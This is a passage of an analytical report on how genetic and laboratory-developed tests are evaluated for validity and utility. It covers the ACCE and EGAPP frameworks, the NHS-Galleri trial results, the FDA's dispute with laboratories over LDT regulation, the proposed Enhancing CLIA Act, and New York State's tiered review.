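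Analytical and clinical validity are not completely separate. Teutsch and colleagues define analytical validity by performance on specimens that represent the population of interest, and an assay that works on fresh blood may fail on old tumor tissue. Still, evidence about the assay can often be reused for another purpose, while a new disease or population needs new clinical evidence.

### EGAPP and its verdicts

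The ACCE project gathered evidence for policymakers and deliberately made no recommendations. In late 2004, the CDC launched a successor, Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP), whose independent working group did make recommendations.

The group first looked for direct evidence that using a test improved patients' outcomes or decisions. A trial like the one for abacavir would be enough, but such trials are rare for genetic tests. Without direct evidence, the group tried to build a chain of evidence showing that the laboratory reads the gene correctly, the gene predicts the disorder, and doctors who know the result can treat patients better.

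The group graded the evidence for each link as convincing, adequate or inadequate. Convincing evidence means that the observed effect is probably real, while inadequate evidence is more likely to reflect flaws in the studies. A comparison of known patients with healthy people, the design behind OvaSure, was useful as an early step but insufficient for introducing a test. The group then judged how certain it was of a net benefit and recommended for or against the test, or found the evidence insufficient. It expected to find the evidence insufficient often, so it could add "encouraging", "neutral" or "discouraging" to that finding.

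Teutsch and colleagues describe a hypothetical test that accurately predicts a serious drug reaction. Doctors already notice and treat the reaction in routine care, and no study has shown that patients do better with the test. The verdict on the test would be "insufficient evidence (neutral)", despite its good analytical and clinical validity.

The group's verdicts varied. In its first, in 2007, it considered testing genes that affect how the body breaks down a common class of antidepressants. Laboratories could read the genes well, but studies had not consistently linked them to how patients fared on the drugs. The group found the evidence insufficient and discouraged the testing. In 2009, it recommended offering tests for Lynch syndrome to people newly diagnosed with colorectal cancer, mainly to benefit their relatives, who could have more frequent colonoscopies if they had inherited the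 condition. In 2011, it recommended against routine testing for factor V Leiden, a variant that makes blood clot more easily, in adults who had already had an unexplained clot. The variant raises the risk of a first clot, but longer treatment with anticoagulants prevents further clots about equally well in patients with and without it.

### An older hierarchy and later frameworks

Fryback and Thornbury proposed a similar scheme before ACCE, in 1991, with six levels of efficacy for medical tests in general. For the abacavir test, the first level is that the laboratory detects the variant, and the second is that the result separates patients who will react from those who won't. The third is that the result changes the doctor's estimate of the risk, and the fourth is that it changes the prescription. The fifth is that fewer patients have a reaction, and the sixth is that the benefit to society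 justifies the cost.

This hierarchy separates the steps between an accurate prediction and a healthier patient, so it can show where a test fails. For example, a doctor may believe a result but have no other drug to prescribe. A reviewer who finds a failure at a low level also doesn't need to study the higher ones. ACCE covers the laboratory in much more detail. EGAPP's main addition was to specify how strong the evidence has to be, which neither scheme does.

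In 2017, the National Academies matched the six levels to the ACCE terms and added personal utility, the value of information to a patient even if no treatment follows from it. They also argued that reviewers should first ask whether the test's purpose is worthwhile. This is a value judgment on which an insurer and a patient may reasonably disagree.

The National Academies also noted that ACCE is hard to apply to newer tests. When doctors sequence thousands of genes in a child with unexplained symptoms, they cannot name the disorder until the result arrives, so they cannot answer the first ACCE question. Nobody knows how many such children have a genetic disorder, so researchers report the diagnostic yield, the share of patients who receive a diagnosis, instead of clinical sensitivity. This substitute is risky because a laboratory that wrongly classified more variants as pathogenic would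 have a higher yield.

Many later frameworks have nevertheless been based on ACCE. Pitini and colleagues found 29 frameworks for evaluating genetic tests published between 2000 and 2017. Just over half drew on ACCE, with 13 based mainly on it and two combining it with health technology assessment, the broader method that health systems use to decide what to pay for. Baccolini, Sciurti and colleagues found a similar share in *From Fragmentation to Standardization* (2026). Of the 24 frameworks they could still retrieve, 12 were based on ACCE and one combined it with health technology assessment. They found no new framework since 2019.

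ACCE's terms are used more widely than its procedure. Hoxhaj and colleagues examined 45 assessments by public agencies in 15 countries and found that most used ACCE's concepts, but only three cited the framework in their methods.

### From validity to utility in the NHS-Galleri trial

A recent trial of Galleri, a cancer blood test, shows how much can remain unproven after researchers have established a test's clinical validity. Galleri checks blood for DNA fragments with chemical marks typical of tumors, and predicts where in the body the cancer started. Its maker, GRAIL, has sold it in the United States as a laboratory-developed test since 2021, according to MedTech Dive. The trial's main paper, *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, describes the test as "clinically validated" and the trial as an evaluation of its clinical utility.

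Researchers recruited about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 through England's National Health Service (NHS). They randomly assigned half to a yearly Galleri test for three years on top of usual care, and half to usual care alone. A companion paper, *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, reports how well the test predicted cancer in the first group.

| Round | People with a result | Positive results | Cancer confirmed after a positive result (PPV) | Cancer diagnosed after a negative result | Clinical sensitivity |
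|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,325 | 722 | 419 (58.0%) | 708 | 37.2% |
| 2 | 64,498 | 518 | 261 (50.4%) | 702 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 62,323 | 561 | 257 (45.8%) | 704 | 26.7% |

The test did well for a screening test at avoiding false positives. Specificity was at least 99.5 percent in every round, and about half of the people with a positive result had cancer. But the test missed more than twice as many cancers as it found. Its negative predictive value of about 99 percent was only slightly higher than the share of first-round participants who had no cancer, which was about 98.4 percent.

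The decline after the first round illustrates that a test's validity depends on how it is used. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test*, a North American study, reported a PPV of 60.3 percent and a sensitivity of 39.3 percent after a single test, close to the figures from the first English round. The first test probably finds many of the easily detectable cancers that have built up over several years, so later tests have fewer to find. Doctors should not quote first-round figures to someone having a third annual test.

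The trial did not meet its main goal of reducing diagnoses of stage 3 or 4 cancer, which has spread beyond its original site or grown extensively. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, reports that such diagnoses were 3 percent more common in the tested group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He quotes a New England Journal of Medicine editorial that gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

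The researchers emphasize a more hopeful result for stage 4 diagnoses alone. These were 14 percent lower in the tested group overall, though Levin-Scherz notes that the difference was not statistically significant. According to the NHS-Galleri team, the reduction among 12 often fast-growing types of cancer was 9 percent in the first year, 22 percent in the second and 26 percent in the third. A growing reduction makes sense because a first test cannot prevent a stage 4 diagnosis in someone whose cancer has already reached that stage. If the test moved some diagnoses from stage 4 to stage 3, the combined count of stage 3 and 4 diagnoses would not change, even though those patients might have better prospects. But a secondary result from a trial that missed its main goal needs confirmation, because researchers choose the main goal in advance so that they cannot pick the most flattering result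 afterward.

Even a clear reduction in stage 4 cancer would not prove that people lived longer. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 70 and kill him at 72. If a blood test finds it at 68 and treatment makes no difference, he survives four years after diagnosis instead of two but still dies on the same day. Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 3,637 cancers diagnosed in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Some of the 237 extra cancers may have been harmless, and others would have been found later anyway. Only longer follow-up can distinguish between them, and the researchers plan to look at deaths in a few years.

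The same numbers can support a much more impressive claim. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) says the test found four to seven times more cancers than standard care alone. In the English trial, screening of any kind found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group, a fourfold difference. But doctors found most of the control group's cancers in other ways, and total diagnoses differed by only 7 percent between the groups.

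In September 2026, the FDA's outside advisers voted ten to none that the test was safe, six to four that it was effective, and seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reports that the advisers wanted the company to drop claims of "early" detection, and that the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision. The votes therefore do not contradict the editorial, which was about utility.

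GRAIL's application contained only the first year of data from the English trial, according to ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026). It also concerned a newer version of the test, which the FDA regards as a completely different product. To link the new version to the existing data, the company ran it on frozen blood from the two studies. This is a sensible way to check how well it predicts cancer, because the researchers know which donors were later diagnosed. But it cannot show whether the new version helps patients, because no doctor acted on its results.

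### Criticisms of ACCE and its successors

Reviewers often find very little evidence. Sun, Bruening and Erinoff (2011) found in *Addressing Challenges in Genetic Test Evaluation* that published research contained little or nothing on the analytical validity of many genetic tests, partly because laboratories generally treat their validation data as proprietary. Experts they consulted suggested that regulators could require laboratories to release the data, or that an accreditor could publish it without naming the laboratories. Defenders of ACCE can reply that exposing such gaps is one of its purposes, and that the cystic fibrosis reviewers did obtain unpublished data. A verdict of "insufficient evidence" still frustrates doctors, who cannot tell from it whether a test is useless or merely unstudied, although EGAPP's extra labels help somewhat.

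The reviews are also slow and expensive. The ACCE project covered five uses of genetic tests in about four years, and EGAPP had selected only eight by the time Teutsch and colleagues described its methods. Palomaki and colleagues admitted that ACCE reports were costly to produce and cumbersome to read, and thought that only a limited number of tests would justify the effort. One response was a "rapid ACCE" review, which uses the same 44 questions but relies on a panel of experts and works best when there is little evidence to read. EGAPP also tried short reviews of whichever link mattered most, which seem better for many tests. A reviewer of the KIF6 heart test, for example, could have skipped the questions about staff and leaflets and examined only the supposed link between the gene and heart disease.

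Baccolini and colleagues object that most of the frameworks are incomplete, and that agencies using different ones cannot easily compare their findings. They suggest replacing them with the HTA Core Model, a European scheme for assessing any health technology, perhaps with a few questions added for genetics. Some of the same researchers wrote one of the 24 frameworks, the only one that covered every topic on their list, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated it. Their willingness to abandon their own framework counts in their favor. A common scheme would help countries share work, but the European model has 136 issues to ACCE's 44 questions, and adding questions does not supply the evidence needed to answer them.

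The framework's most serious weakness is that laboratories can ignore it. ACCE made no recommendations, and EGAPP had no regulatory authority. A company could sell a test without answering any of the 44 questions, or keep selling it after an unfavorable verdict. Voluntary advice can still change practice, as the revised cystic fibrosis standards show. Separating the evidence from the decision also lets health systems with different budgets and values use the same review. The questions have more influence when funders use them to choose which tests to cover. The UK Genetic Testing Network, for example, adapted ACCE into a "gene dossier", a standard form for presenting the evidence on a test, to help decide which tests the health service should provide.

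## The American dispute over who should check clinical claims

Since the 1990s, Americans have argued over whether a federal agency should make laboratories show that a test predicts what they say it does. Few of the parties now object to that in principle, but they disagree about who should judge the evidence and whether patients should have to wait for that judgment before they can get a test.

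### Three decades of proposals

In 1997, a federal Task Force on Genetic Testing recommended that laboratories collect evidence of clinical validity before offering a genetic test and submit that evidence to outside review. In 2000, the advisory committee whose terms became the ACCE headings proposed that the FDA review all new genetic tests. A successor committee also favored FDA oversight in 2008, and asked for a mandatory public register of tests. The National Institutes of Health opened a register in 2012, but it is voluntary.

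Reformers also sought changes under CLIA. Its regulations divide testing into specialties such as microbiology, some of which have extra rules on staff and proficiency testing, and patient groups wanted a specialty for genetics. CMS dropped a plan for one in 2006 and rejected a petition for it the next year, arguing that existing specialties covered genetic tests. The new specialty might have reduced laboratory errors, but it would have done little about unsupported clinical claims.

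Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976, but the agency left most LDTs alone. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, explains that specialists at a single hospital typically performed an LDT by hand at the time, in small numbers. When the FDA suggested in 1992 that it could regulate LDTs, laboratories objected, and the agency assured them that it did not intend to do so routinely. By 2010, when the agency said it was reconsidering, companies were running complex automated tests and marketing them nationwide.

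In 2014, the FDA published draft guidance that would have phased in regulation of laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) over nine years. In 2016, a House committee told the agency to stop and work with Congress on a law instead. FDA's *Discussion Paper on Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2017), which appeared a week before a new president took office, offered a milder plan that was based on more than 300 sets of comments and had no legal force. Under this plan, the agency would generally have left existing tests alone, exempted low-risk tests and tests for rare diseases, and phased in review of the rest over four years.

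Congress then considered two opposing bills, neither of which passed. The VALID Act would have put kits and LDTs under a single FDA system, while the VITAL Act would have left LDTs to CLIA.

### The FDA's twenty cases

In November 2015, the FDA tried to show why oversight mattered by releasing a report on 20 laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) that it said had harmed patients or might have. Sachs (2015), in *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory Developed Tests*, suggested that the timing was partly a response to questions about the evidence of harm at an earlier congressional hearing. A month later, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published a rebuttal arguing that FDA oversight might have prevented harm from only a few of the tests.

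The FDA's complaints and AMP's replies are easier to weigh if one sorts the cases by where the main fault lay.

| Main fault | Cases | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 5 | Vitamin D; HPV, the virus behind cervical cancer; HER2 in breast tumors; BRAF in melanoma; a leukemia mutation |
| Clinical claim | 10 | OvaCheck; OvaSure; PreOvar (ovarian cancer risk); OncoVue (breast cancer risk); KIF6 (heart disease); FM/a (fibromyalgia); XMRV (chronic fatigue syndrome); Prolaris (prostate cancer); Target Now and a Duke University test (choice of cancer drugs) |
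| Use by doctors | 1 | Heavy metals in urine |
| More than one of these | 4 | Lyme disease; whooping cough; prenatal screening; autism |

On the measurement cases, AMP argues that CLIA is the better remedy. The vitamin D errors arose because some of a company's laboratories had not followed its procedures and some calibration material may have been faulty. An FDA reviewer reading a file before the test went on sale would probably have missed both problems. But CLIA did not always work here either. In the HPV case, laboratories used FDA-approved tests on samples in a collection fluid that the approval did not cover. AMP concedes that CLIA's inspectors or accreditors had failed to make sure that the laboratories validated the change, but adds that the fluid caused false negatives only in artificial samples stored for more than five weeks.

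AMP's best argument concerns BRAF, a gene that doctors check before prescribing certain melanoma drugs. The FDA-approved test reliably detected only one mutation, V600E, so patients with another, such as V600K, could miss out on a drug that might help them. Similarly, the approved test for a related gene, KRAS, still covered mutations in only one part of the gene after medical guidelines began recommending checks of two more. Laboratories did the extended testing with their own methods. A doctor who could order only approved tests could not have followed the guidelines.

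AMP's replies on the clinical claims are weaker. For eight of the 20 tests, including KIF6, OvaSure and the fibromyalgia test, it says outside experts working under CLIA should or could have assessed them. CLIA had no system for such reviews in 2015, so AMP was in effect agreeing that someone should have checked these claims and disagreeing only about who should have done it.

The chronic fatigue test shows how little ordinary inspection could have done. Researchers had linked the disease to a virus called XMRV, but the link came from contamination in the original research. AMP blames laboratory operations, which CLIA covers, but it also says that every laboratory offering the test probably detected the virus correctly. If so, an inspector would have found nothing wrong with their measurements.

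Two of the ten are poor examples of what FDA review would fix. The FDA complained that nobody had shown that Prolaris improved patients' outcomes. The agency does not ordinarily require evidence of this kind of benefit, known as clinical utility, though it can object if a laboratory claims the benefit without evidence. The Duke test rested on falsified research, and AMP points out that the FDA looked at one of the trials in 2009 without uncovering the misconduct.

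In the heavy-metals case, doctors gave patients a drug that draws metals into the urine, then collected a sample. A laboratory could measure the metal accurately without knowing about the drug, and the doctor could treat the high reading as poisoning. AMP says that state medical boards should deal with such doctors, and it makes much the same argument about prenatal screening. AMP is right that no review of a test can stop a doctor from skipping the confirmatory amniocentesis, but a reviewer can make a company tell doctors how often a positive result is wrong.

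The FDA chose these 20 tests because they were troubling, so they cannot show how common bad LDTs are. Neither can AMP's statement that they are a tiny fraction of the thousands in use, because nobody had checked the rest in the same way.

### Eight false positives for Lyme disease

AMP made a similar mistake when it calculated how often tests give false positives for Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. It said the FDA's report mentioned eight false positives among 50,000 to 70,000 tests, so "only 0.016%" were falsely positive.

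The arithmetic is right for 50,000 tests, but the result counts only the false positives that were noticed, so it is not an error rate. A false positive is noticed only if a doctor later rules out Lyme disease, suspects the test and tells someone. Suppose a laboratory tested 60,000 people, 54,000 of whom did not have the disease, and wrongly reported 5 percent of those as positive. It would have made 2,700 false reports, but if only about one in 340 were noticed, it would know of eight. To measure the false positive rate, researchers have to test people they know do not have the disease. AMP's figure is also hard to reconcile with its statement, in the same passage, that both kinds of Lyme test have high false positive rates.

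Researchers had done the right sort of study on one Lyme test, which looks for the bacterium's proteins in urine. NIAID's *Reliability of Blood and Urine Tests for Lyme Disease* (2001), a statement from a federal research institute, describes the study. The researchers took urine from ten healthy volunteers with no history of the disease, divided each sample into five portions, and had the manufacturer, IgeneX, test all 50. IgeneX reported 33 as positive, four as borderline and 13 as negative. Every volunteer had at least one positive portion. The five portions from one volunteer gave readings of 259, 0, 371, 59 and 151 nanograms per milliliter.

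Ten volunteers is a small sample, but the result is too extreme to attribute to chance. If fewer than 74 percent of healthy people would get at least one positive in five tries, the chance of all ten volunteers doing so would be below one in 20.

This was a basic analytical failure, because the five portions came from the same urine and nothing about the volunteers can explain the differences. The researchers also tested an antibody blood test on 21 patients who had taken antibiotics for Lyme disease but still had symptoms. It was positive for 14 of them and negative for all ten healthy volunteers, and it gave the same result for every patient when repeated. The blood test was therefore precise, even though it missed a third of these patients. The urine test's results varied too much for anyone to work out what they could predict.

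AMP defends false positives on Lyme tests as a trade-off for catching the disease early. A lower cutoff does involve that trade-off, but random scatter both produces false positives in healthy people and can hide the disease in sick people. AMP also says that doctors misuse Lyme tests on people who are unlikely to have the disease, which would lower the PPV of any test but does not explain why the five portions disagreed.

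The case partly supports each side. Precision falls under CLIA, as AMP says, but outside researchers exposed the problem when the test was already widely used. CDC's *Laboratory tests and practices that are not currently recommended* still lists urine tests of this kind and advises doctors to use tests that the FDA has cleared or approved.

### The 2024 rule and the arguments over it

After the VALID Act failed, the FDA acted alone. On May 6, 2024, it added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of the test products it regulates as devices. The agency planned to enforce the rule in stages over four years, starting with requirements to report problems and ending with premarket review. It said it would generally not enforce some or all of the requirements for several groups of tests, including tests already on sale that laboratories did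 not change much. Most existing tests could therefore have stayed on sale without a review of their clinical evidence.

The main argument for premarket review is that patients should not bear the risk while someone finds out whether a test works. The FDA wrote in 2017 that women had undergone major surgery after ovarian cancer screening before anyone showed that the screening tests did not work. Several patient and cancer organizations accepted this argument. When the rule reached court, Public Citizen, the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, an association of cancer doctors and three other groups filed a joint brief supporting the FDA.

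Supporters also want the same rules for LDTs and kits. If CMS oversaw LDTs and the FDA oversaw kits, a manufacturer's test would start under the FDA, pass to CMS when a laboratory modified it, and return to the FDA if the manufacturer changed its own version, though the risk to patients might be the same. A laboratory could also undercut a competitor that had paid for proper studies. This argument may be sound even though kit manufacturers have a commercial interest in it. They generally supported the FDA's 2014 plan, as did many patient groups and insurers.

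The officials Shuren and Hughes said in 2024 that CMS lacked the expertise to check clinical claims, whereas the FDA has reviewed diagnostic tests for decades. This is a good reason not to give CMS the job as it stands, but a weaker reason to rule it out permanently, since the agency could hire reviewers or use outside ones, as AMP proposes. The FDA responds that taxpayers would then be paying for two sets of experts.

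One argument against the FDA's rule is its cost, which the agency estimated at $12.57 billion to $78.99 billion over two decades. The FDA also conceded that laboratories might raise prices and spend less on new tests. It expected the rule to affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories and about 10,013 new tests a year, or about 40 every working day, though not all of these would have needed premarket review. The number of tests is uncertain. In 2017, the agency said that New York State's reviewers, who handled about 1,100 new and modified LDTs a year, might be seeing half of the total. That implies a total of only about 2,200 a year.

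The cost per patient could be highest for rare diseases. If the studies and paperwork for one test cost $300,000, a laboratory that runs the test 100,000 times a year could recover this over five years by charging 60 cents more each time. A laboratory that runs a test for a rare disease 40 times a year would have to charge $1,500 more, and might stop offering it. Because of this concern, the FDA proposed exempting such tests in 2017, and in 2024 it made an exception for tests that a health system develops for its own patients' unmet needs. An exemption keeps the test available, but some commenters on the 2014 plan objected that it also removes the check from the tests doctors have the least experience with.

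The BRAF and KRAS cases are good evidence that approved tests can fall behind medical knowledge. The number of patients a slower system would harm is harder to estimate. AMP cites a study of prenatal screening for extra chromosomes, which laboratories introduced without FDA review. The study estimated that the screening would reduce invasive procedures by 60 percent and the resulting losses of normal fetuses by 73.5 percent. Some of that benefit would have been lost if review had delayed the screening. But the lack of review also let laboratories add the microdeletion screens described earlier, whose positive results were mostly wrong.

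Laboratory doctors also regard designing and interpreting a test as medical judgment, which the FDA has no authority to regulate. A good pathologist does weigh a result against a patient's symptoms, but this protects the patient only if the doctor has some other way to notice a mistake. A doctor with a puzzling Lyme result can examine the patient again, whereas a doctor who received a KIF6 result could not tell that the gene was irrelevant to heart disease.

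According to the FDA's 2017 paper, once the clinical validity of a kind of test is well established, later laboratories could generally rely on the published evidence instead of repeating the studies. The heaviest burden would therefore have fallen on the first laboratory to link a new marker to a disease, whose claim also most needs checking.

### Why the court struck the rule down

The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), whose members include Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued the FDA within weeks, and AMP sued in August 2024. On March 31, 2025, Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, sided with them and vacated the rule nationwide. Enforcement was due to begin that May, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025).

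The case depended on the meaning of "device". The legal definition is a list that includes instruments, machines, implants and any "in vitro reagent", a substance used in tests outside the body. Papagiannopoulos reports Jordan's conclusion that everything on the list is a physical object, while an LDT is a service that trained professionals perform. An X-ray machine is a device, but a radiologist's reading of the X-ray is not. The FDA argued that a laboratory's reagents and instruments work together as a "test system", which is a device whoever assembles it. Jordan thought that by this reasoning a heart operation would also be a device, because the surgeon uses instruments and sutures.

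He also argued from history that if the FDA had held this power since 1976, the CLIA amendments of 1988 would have been "largely, if not entirely, pointless". The FDA's theory also implied that laboratories had been breaking the law for nearly 50 years and had avoided possible criminal penalties only because the agency chose not to enforce the law.

The argument from the definition is stronger than the one about CLIA. A hospital that uses an FDA-reviewed kit must also obey CLIA, and both laws serve a purpose, because the FDA examines the kit's design and CLIA governs how the hospital runs it. The FDA made this argument and added that its own review is what helps ensure that results are clinically valid. Jordan thought Congress had assigned physical products to the FDA and laboratory services to the agency that administers CLIA.

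He did not decide whether the FDA's policy was sensible or whether anyone should review clinical claims. He also defined LDTs as the work of a single laboratory and did not address tests that someone else helps to develop. The FDA had acted against OvaSure over that issue.

An earlier Supreme Court ruling may have helped the laboratories. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court held that judges should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. The government did not appeal Jordan's decision, and the FDA formally rescinded the rule in September 2025. Its review of kits has not changed.

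### What the Enhancing CLIA Act would require

On May 19, 2026, Representative Dunn of Florida introduced a different solution in the U.S. House, the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (H.R. 8890). The bill would confirm that LDTs are not devices and would write both kinds of validity into CLIA. It defines analytical validity in the usual way, and clinical validity as a test's ability to give information that is "accurate and reliable for its stated clinical purpose".

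Starting two years after enactment, the bill would bar laboratories from offering an LDT to patients without "a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity". This would be a change, since CLIA now leaves clinical validity to the laboratory. The FDA's standard for tests uses nearly the same phrase. But FDA reviewers decide whether a manufacturer's evidence provides that assurance, whereas under the bill a laboratory would meet the standard if it held "documented evidence" supporting the test's purpose.

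The bill lists 11 kinds of evidence without ranking them, and one may be enough. The list includes peer-reviewed papers, clinical guidelines, patient registries and clinical validation studies, but also bench studies (laboratory experiments) and "case studies or histories".

The invented test for variant V does nothing to predict hearing loss, yet a laboratory could support it with dozens of accurate case histories of carriers who went deaf. Case histories describe people who have both the marker and the disease, so they cannot show how often the marker occurs in healthy people. Peer review is not a sufficient safeguard either, because the data behind OvaSure appeared in a peer-reviewed paper.

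The list is partly defensible. For a disease with 30 known patients in the world, case histories may be the only evidence available, and a few severely affected families can be strong evidence. The FDA's device regulations also accept well-documented case histories by qualified experts, though not isolated case reports. The bill also requires that the evidence support the test's ability to achieve its purpose "reliably and accurately". A strict official could conclude that case histories alone almost never meet this requirement for a common disease, while a lenient one could accept any published paper. How demanding the standard is therefore depends on who applies it, and the first person to do so works for the laboratory.

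Under the bill, no outsider would have to review the evidence before patients take the test. A laboratory could ask an approved third party for a "supplemental affirmation" that the test meets the bill's standard, and the reviewer would have 60 days to answer. The FDA could be one of these reviewers, but it would have to apply the bill's standard, not its own. Approval by New York or a favorable technical assessment by MolDX, a Medicare program, would automatically count as an affirmation. Laboratories would have some reason to seek an affirmation, because Medicare's national coverage decisions would treat it as equivalent to FDA clearance or approval.

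A laboratory that failed a review could try another reviewer at any time. The reviewer would alert the government only in the worst cases, such as deceptive claims or probable serious harm, and only if the laboratory kept offering the test. Laboratories would have to report affirmations to a new central database, but not refusals, so a patient could not tell a test that had failed three reviews from one that nobody had reviewed.

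The database would still be an advance. Laboratories would have to list each LDT with its purpose, the disease it concerns and a summary of how well it performs. Once the database was running, a laboratory introducing a test without an affirmation would also have to summarize the clinical evidence within 30 days of first using the test on patients. Outside experts could then challenge a weak claim, as they did with OvaCheck. Tests introduced before the two years were up would not need the summary of clinical evidence. The bill also protects trade secrets and provides only that the public website "may include" what laboratories submit.

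Laboratories would have five days to report an inaccurate result that may have caused a death or an imminent threat to public health, and would report other serious harm every quarter. These reports would be most useful for catching measurement errors. A laboratory that read KIF6 correctly and told a patient she was at low risk of heart disease could argue that its result was accurate, so it had nothing to report.

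The government would gain a power it lacked in the KIF6 case. If credible information suggested that a test did not meet the standard, the Secretary of Health and Human Services could demand an explanation and then order the laboratory to stop offering the test. The laboratory would have 45 days to reply and the Secretary 45 days to decide, with up to 90 more if the problem seemed fixable. Patients could keep taking the test for up to six months, but that is better than waiting for demand to fall.

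However, the Secretary can use this power against a test that has an affirmation only when the laboratory promotes the test for a purpose that the affirmation does not support. Affirmations do not normally expire. Suppose a reviewer affirmed a KIF6-like test based on early studies, and better studies then refuted them. The test would no longer meet the standard, but the Secretary could not use this procedure to stop it. The government might still act against the laboratory's certificate because the laboratory broke the general rule, but that remedy is slower and less targeted.

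The bill would also bar the Secretary from delegating these decisions to the FDA, so CMS would need the scientific expertise it is said to lack. An LDT could include outside research and intellectual property if the laboratory took responsibility, which would remove the FDA's legal objection to OvaSure, that Yale had designed it.

### Whether CMS could act without Congress

In July 2026, CMS and the CDC requested comments on CLIA. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which had recently defeated the FDA in court, replied on September 14 that CMS should "explicitly require clinical laboratories to establish the clinical validity" of every test they develop.

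AMP believes CMS can do this by regulation because the statute already requires it to set standards for "valid and reliable" testing. CMS has long read those words more narrowly. Jordan's decision gives AMP some support because it cites a congressional report that described CLIA as a single, unified system for regulating laboratory services. If the FDA has no role in LDTs and CLIA is the whole system, either CLIA covers clinical validity or no federal law on laboratories does. But after *Loper Bright*, a laboratory that opposed such a rule could ask a judge to decide independently what "valid" means, as AMP and ACLA did with "device".

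AMP's proposed list of acceptable evidence closely resembles the one in H.R. 8890. It keeps case histories, leaves out bench studies, and adds clinical trials and studies that compare patients with healthy people (case-control studies). As under H.R. 8890, a laboratory could rely on whichever kind of evidence it had.

AMP also says in the letter that molecular laboratory professionals already confirm a test's clinical validity before choosing it, so the requirement would only formalize what they do. As evidence of quality, AMP cites a decade of good proficiency testing results and a 2018 comparison of LDTs with FDA-approved kits for three cancer genes. Those results are evidence that laboratories find the right mutations, but not that they choose markers that predict disease. Under the rule AMP now proposes, an inspector could ask for a laboratory's clinical evidence for a test like OvaSure,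 but CMS would have to find someone able to judge it.

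## How New York, Medicare contractors and the European Union check clinical validity

New York State, some of Medicare's contractors and certification bodies in the European Union already employ people who can judge evidence of clinical validity. New York decides whether a laboratory may test samples collected in the state, the contractors decide whether Medicare will pay for a test, and the European bodies decide whether a manufacturer may sell a kit.

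### New York State

New York has reviewed laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) since 1991. A laboratory anywhere in the world needs a state permit before it can test samples from New York. It also needs the state's approval for each LDT it uses on those samples, unless the FDA has cleared or approved the test. According to the law firm McGuireWoods's *New York Overhauls Clinical Laboratory Director Qualifications* (2026), 665 laboratories hold permits. The New York State Department of Health's *CLEP Releases LDT Review Data* reports that 77 percent of the 2,665 applications received from 2018 through 2020 came from outside the state. The state's scientists therefore review tests for much of the country. Patients elsewhere do not always benefit from these reviews because, according to the FDA (2024), some laboratories run one version of a test on New York samples and another on everyone else's.

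The department's *General Checklist* (2025) requires a laboratory to state the test's clinical purpose and send its procedures, sample reports, raw data and published papers on its clinical validity. To support its figures for clinical sensitivity and specificity, the laboratory must explain how it determined which people had the disease, how it hid this from the technicians, and how it resolved unclear results. If a test combines several measurements into a risk score, the laboratory must validate the score as well as each measurement.

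The state also told the FDA that applications must include data on the people the test is meant for, such as those with or without symptoms. A reviewer applying this rule would have had good grounds for sending OvaSure back, because its study compared healthy women with women already diagnosed with cancer. The inflated PPV might have been harder to catch, since the checklist has applicants report sensitivity, specificity "and/or predictive values". The checklist sets no minimum for any of these figures, so the state's scientists decide what is good enough.

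New York's reviewers do not read every application before patients take the test. Since 2016, a panel has sorted laboratory-developed tests by risk, based mainly on how well the laboratory has mastered the method and how badly a wrong result could hurt someone. The *Tiered Evaluation of Laboratory Developed Tests Policy* (2023) describes three main tiers.

| Tier | Typical test | When testing can start | Review of the full evidence |
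|---|---|---|---|
| High | A method new to the laboratory; a wrong result could cause serious harm | After full approval | Always |
| Moderate | A method the laboratory has mastered; a wrong result could cause serious harm | As soon as the state assigns the tier | Later, and sometimes deferred indefinitely |
| Low | A method the laboratory has mastered; a wrong result would do little harm | As soon as the state assigns the tier | Not normally |

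Laboratories usually learn their tier within three to six weeks of sending a complete package. The department gives no timeline for reviewing high-risk tests. When reviewers ask for more information, the laboratory has 60 business days to reply and can request an extension. If it doesn't reply, a high-risk application becomes inactive and a moderate-risk test loses its conditional approval.

This system has a weakness in how it checks clinical validity. A method counts as well-established if the laboratory has a record of sound applications using similar technology, and either a regulator has approved the method before or several published papers show that it has made a difference in medicine. A laboratory can meet these conditions without any evidence about the marker it wants to test for. Suppose an experienced genetics laboratory had proposed the KIF6 heart test, using a method New York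 had already approved for other genes. The panel could have rated the test moderate risk, and the laboratory could have started testing before anyone examined the supposed link to heart disease. An alert panel might have prevented this, because laboratories must describe their clinical evidence on the form the panel reads, and the department can withhold conditional approval. But the policy also allows reviewers to postpone their review of a moderate-risk test indefinitely if the method is well-established.

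An exemption can further reduce the work for experienced laboratories. Once the state has approved a representative set of a laboratory's tests that use one method, the laboratory can add others by submitting summaries of the analytical and clinical data. "Wellness" tests that make no medical claims may not need evaluation if the report carries a disclaimer. *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics*, a review for pathologists, adds that laboratories need not submit certain long-established methods, such as common tissue stains.

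### How often New York finds problems

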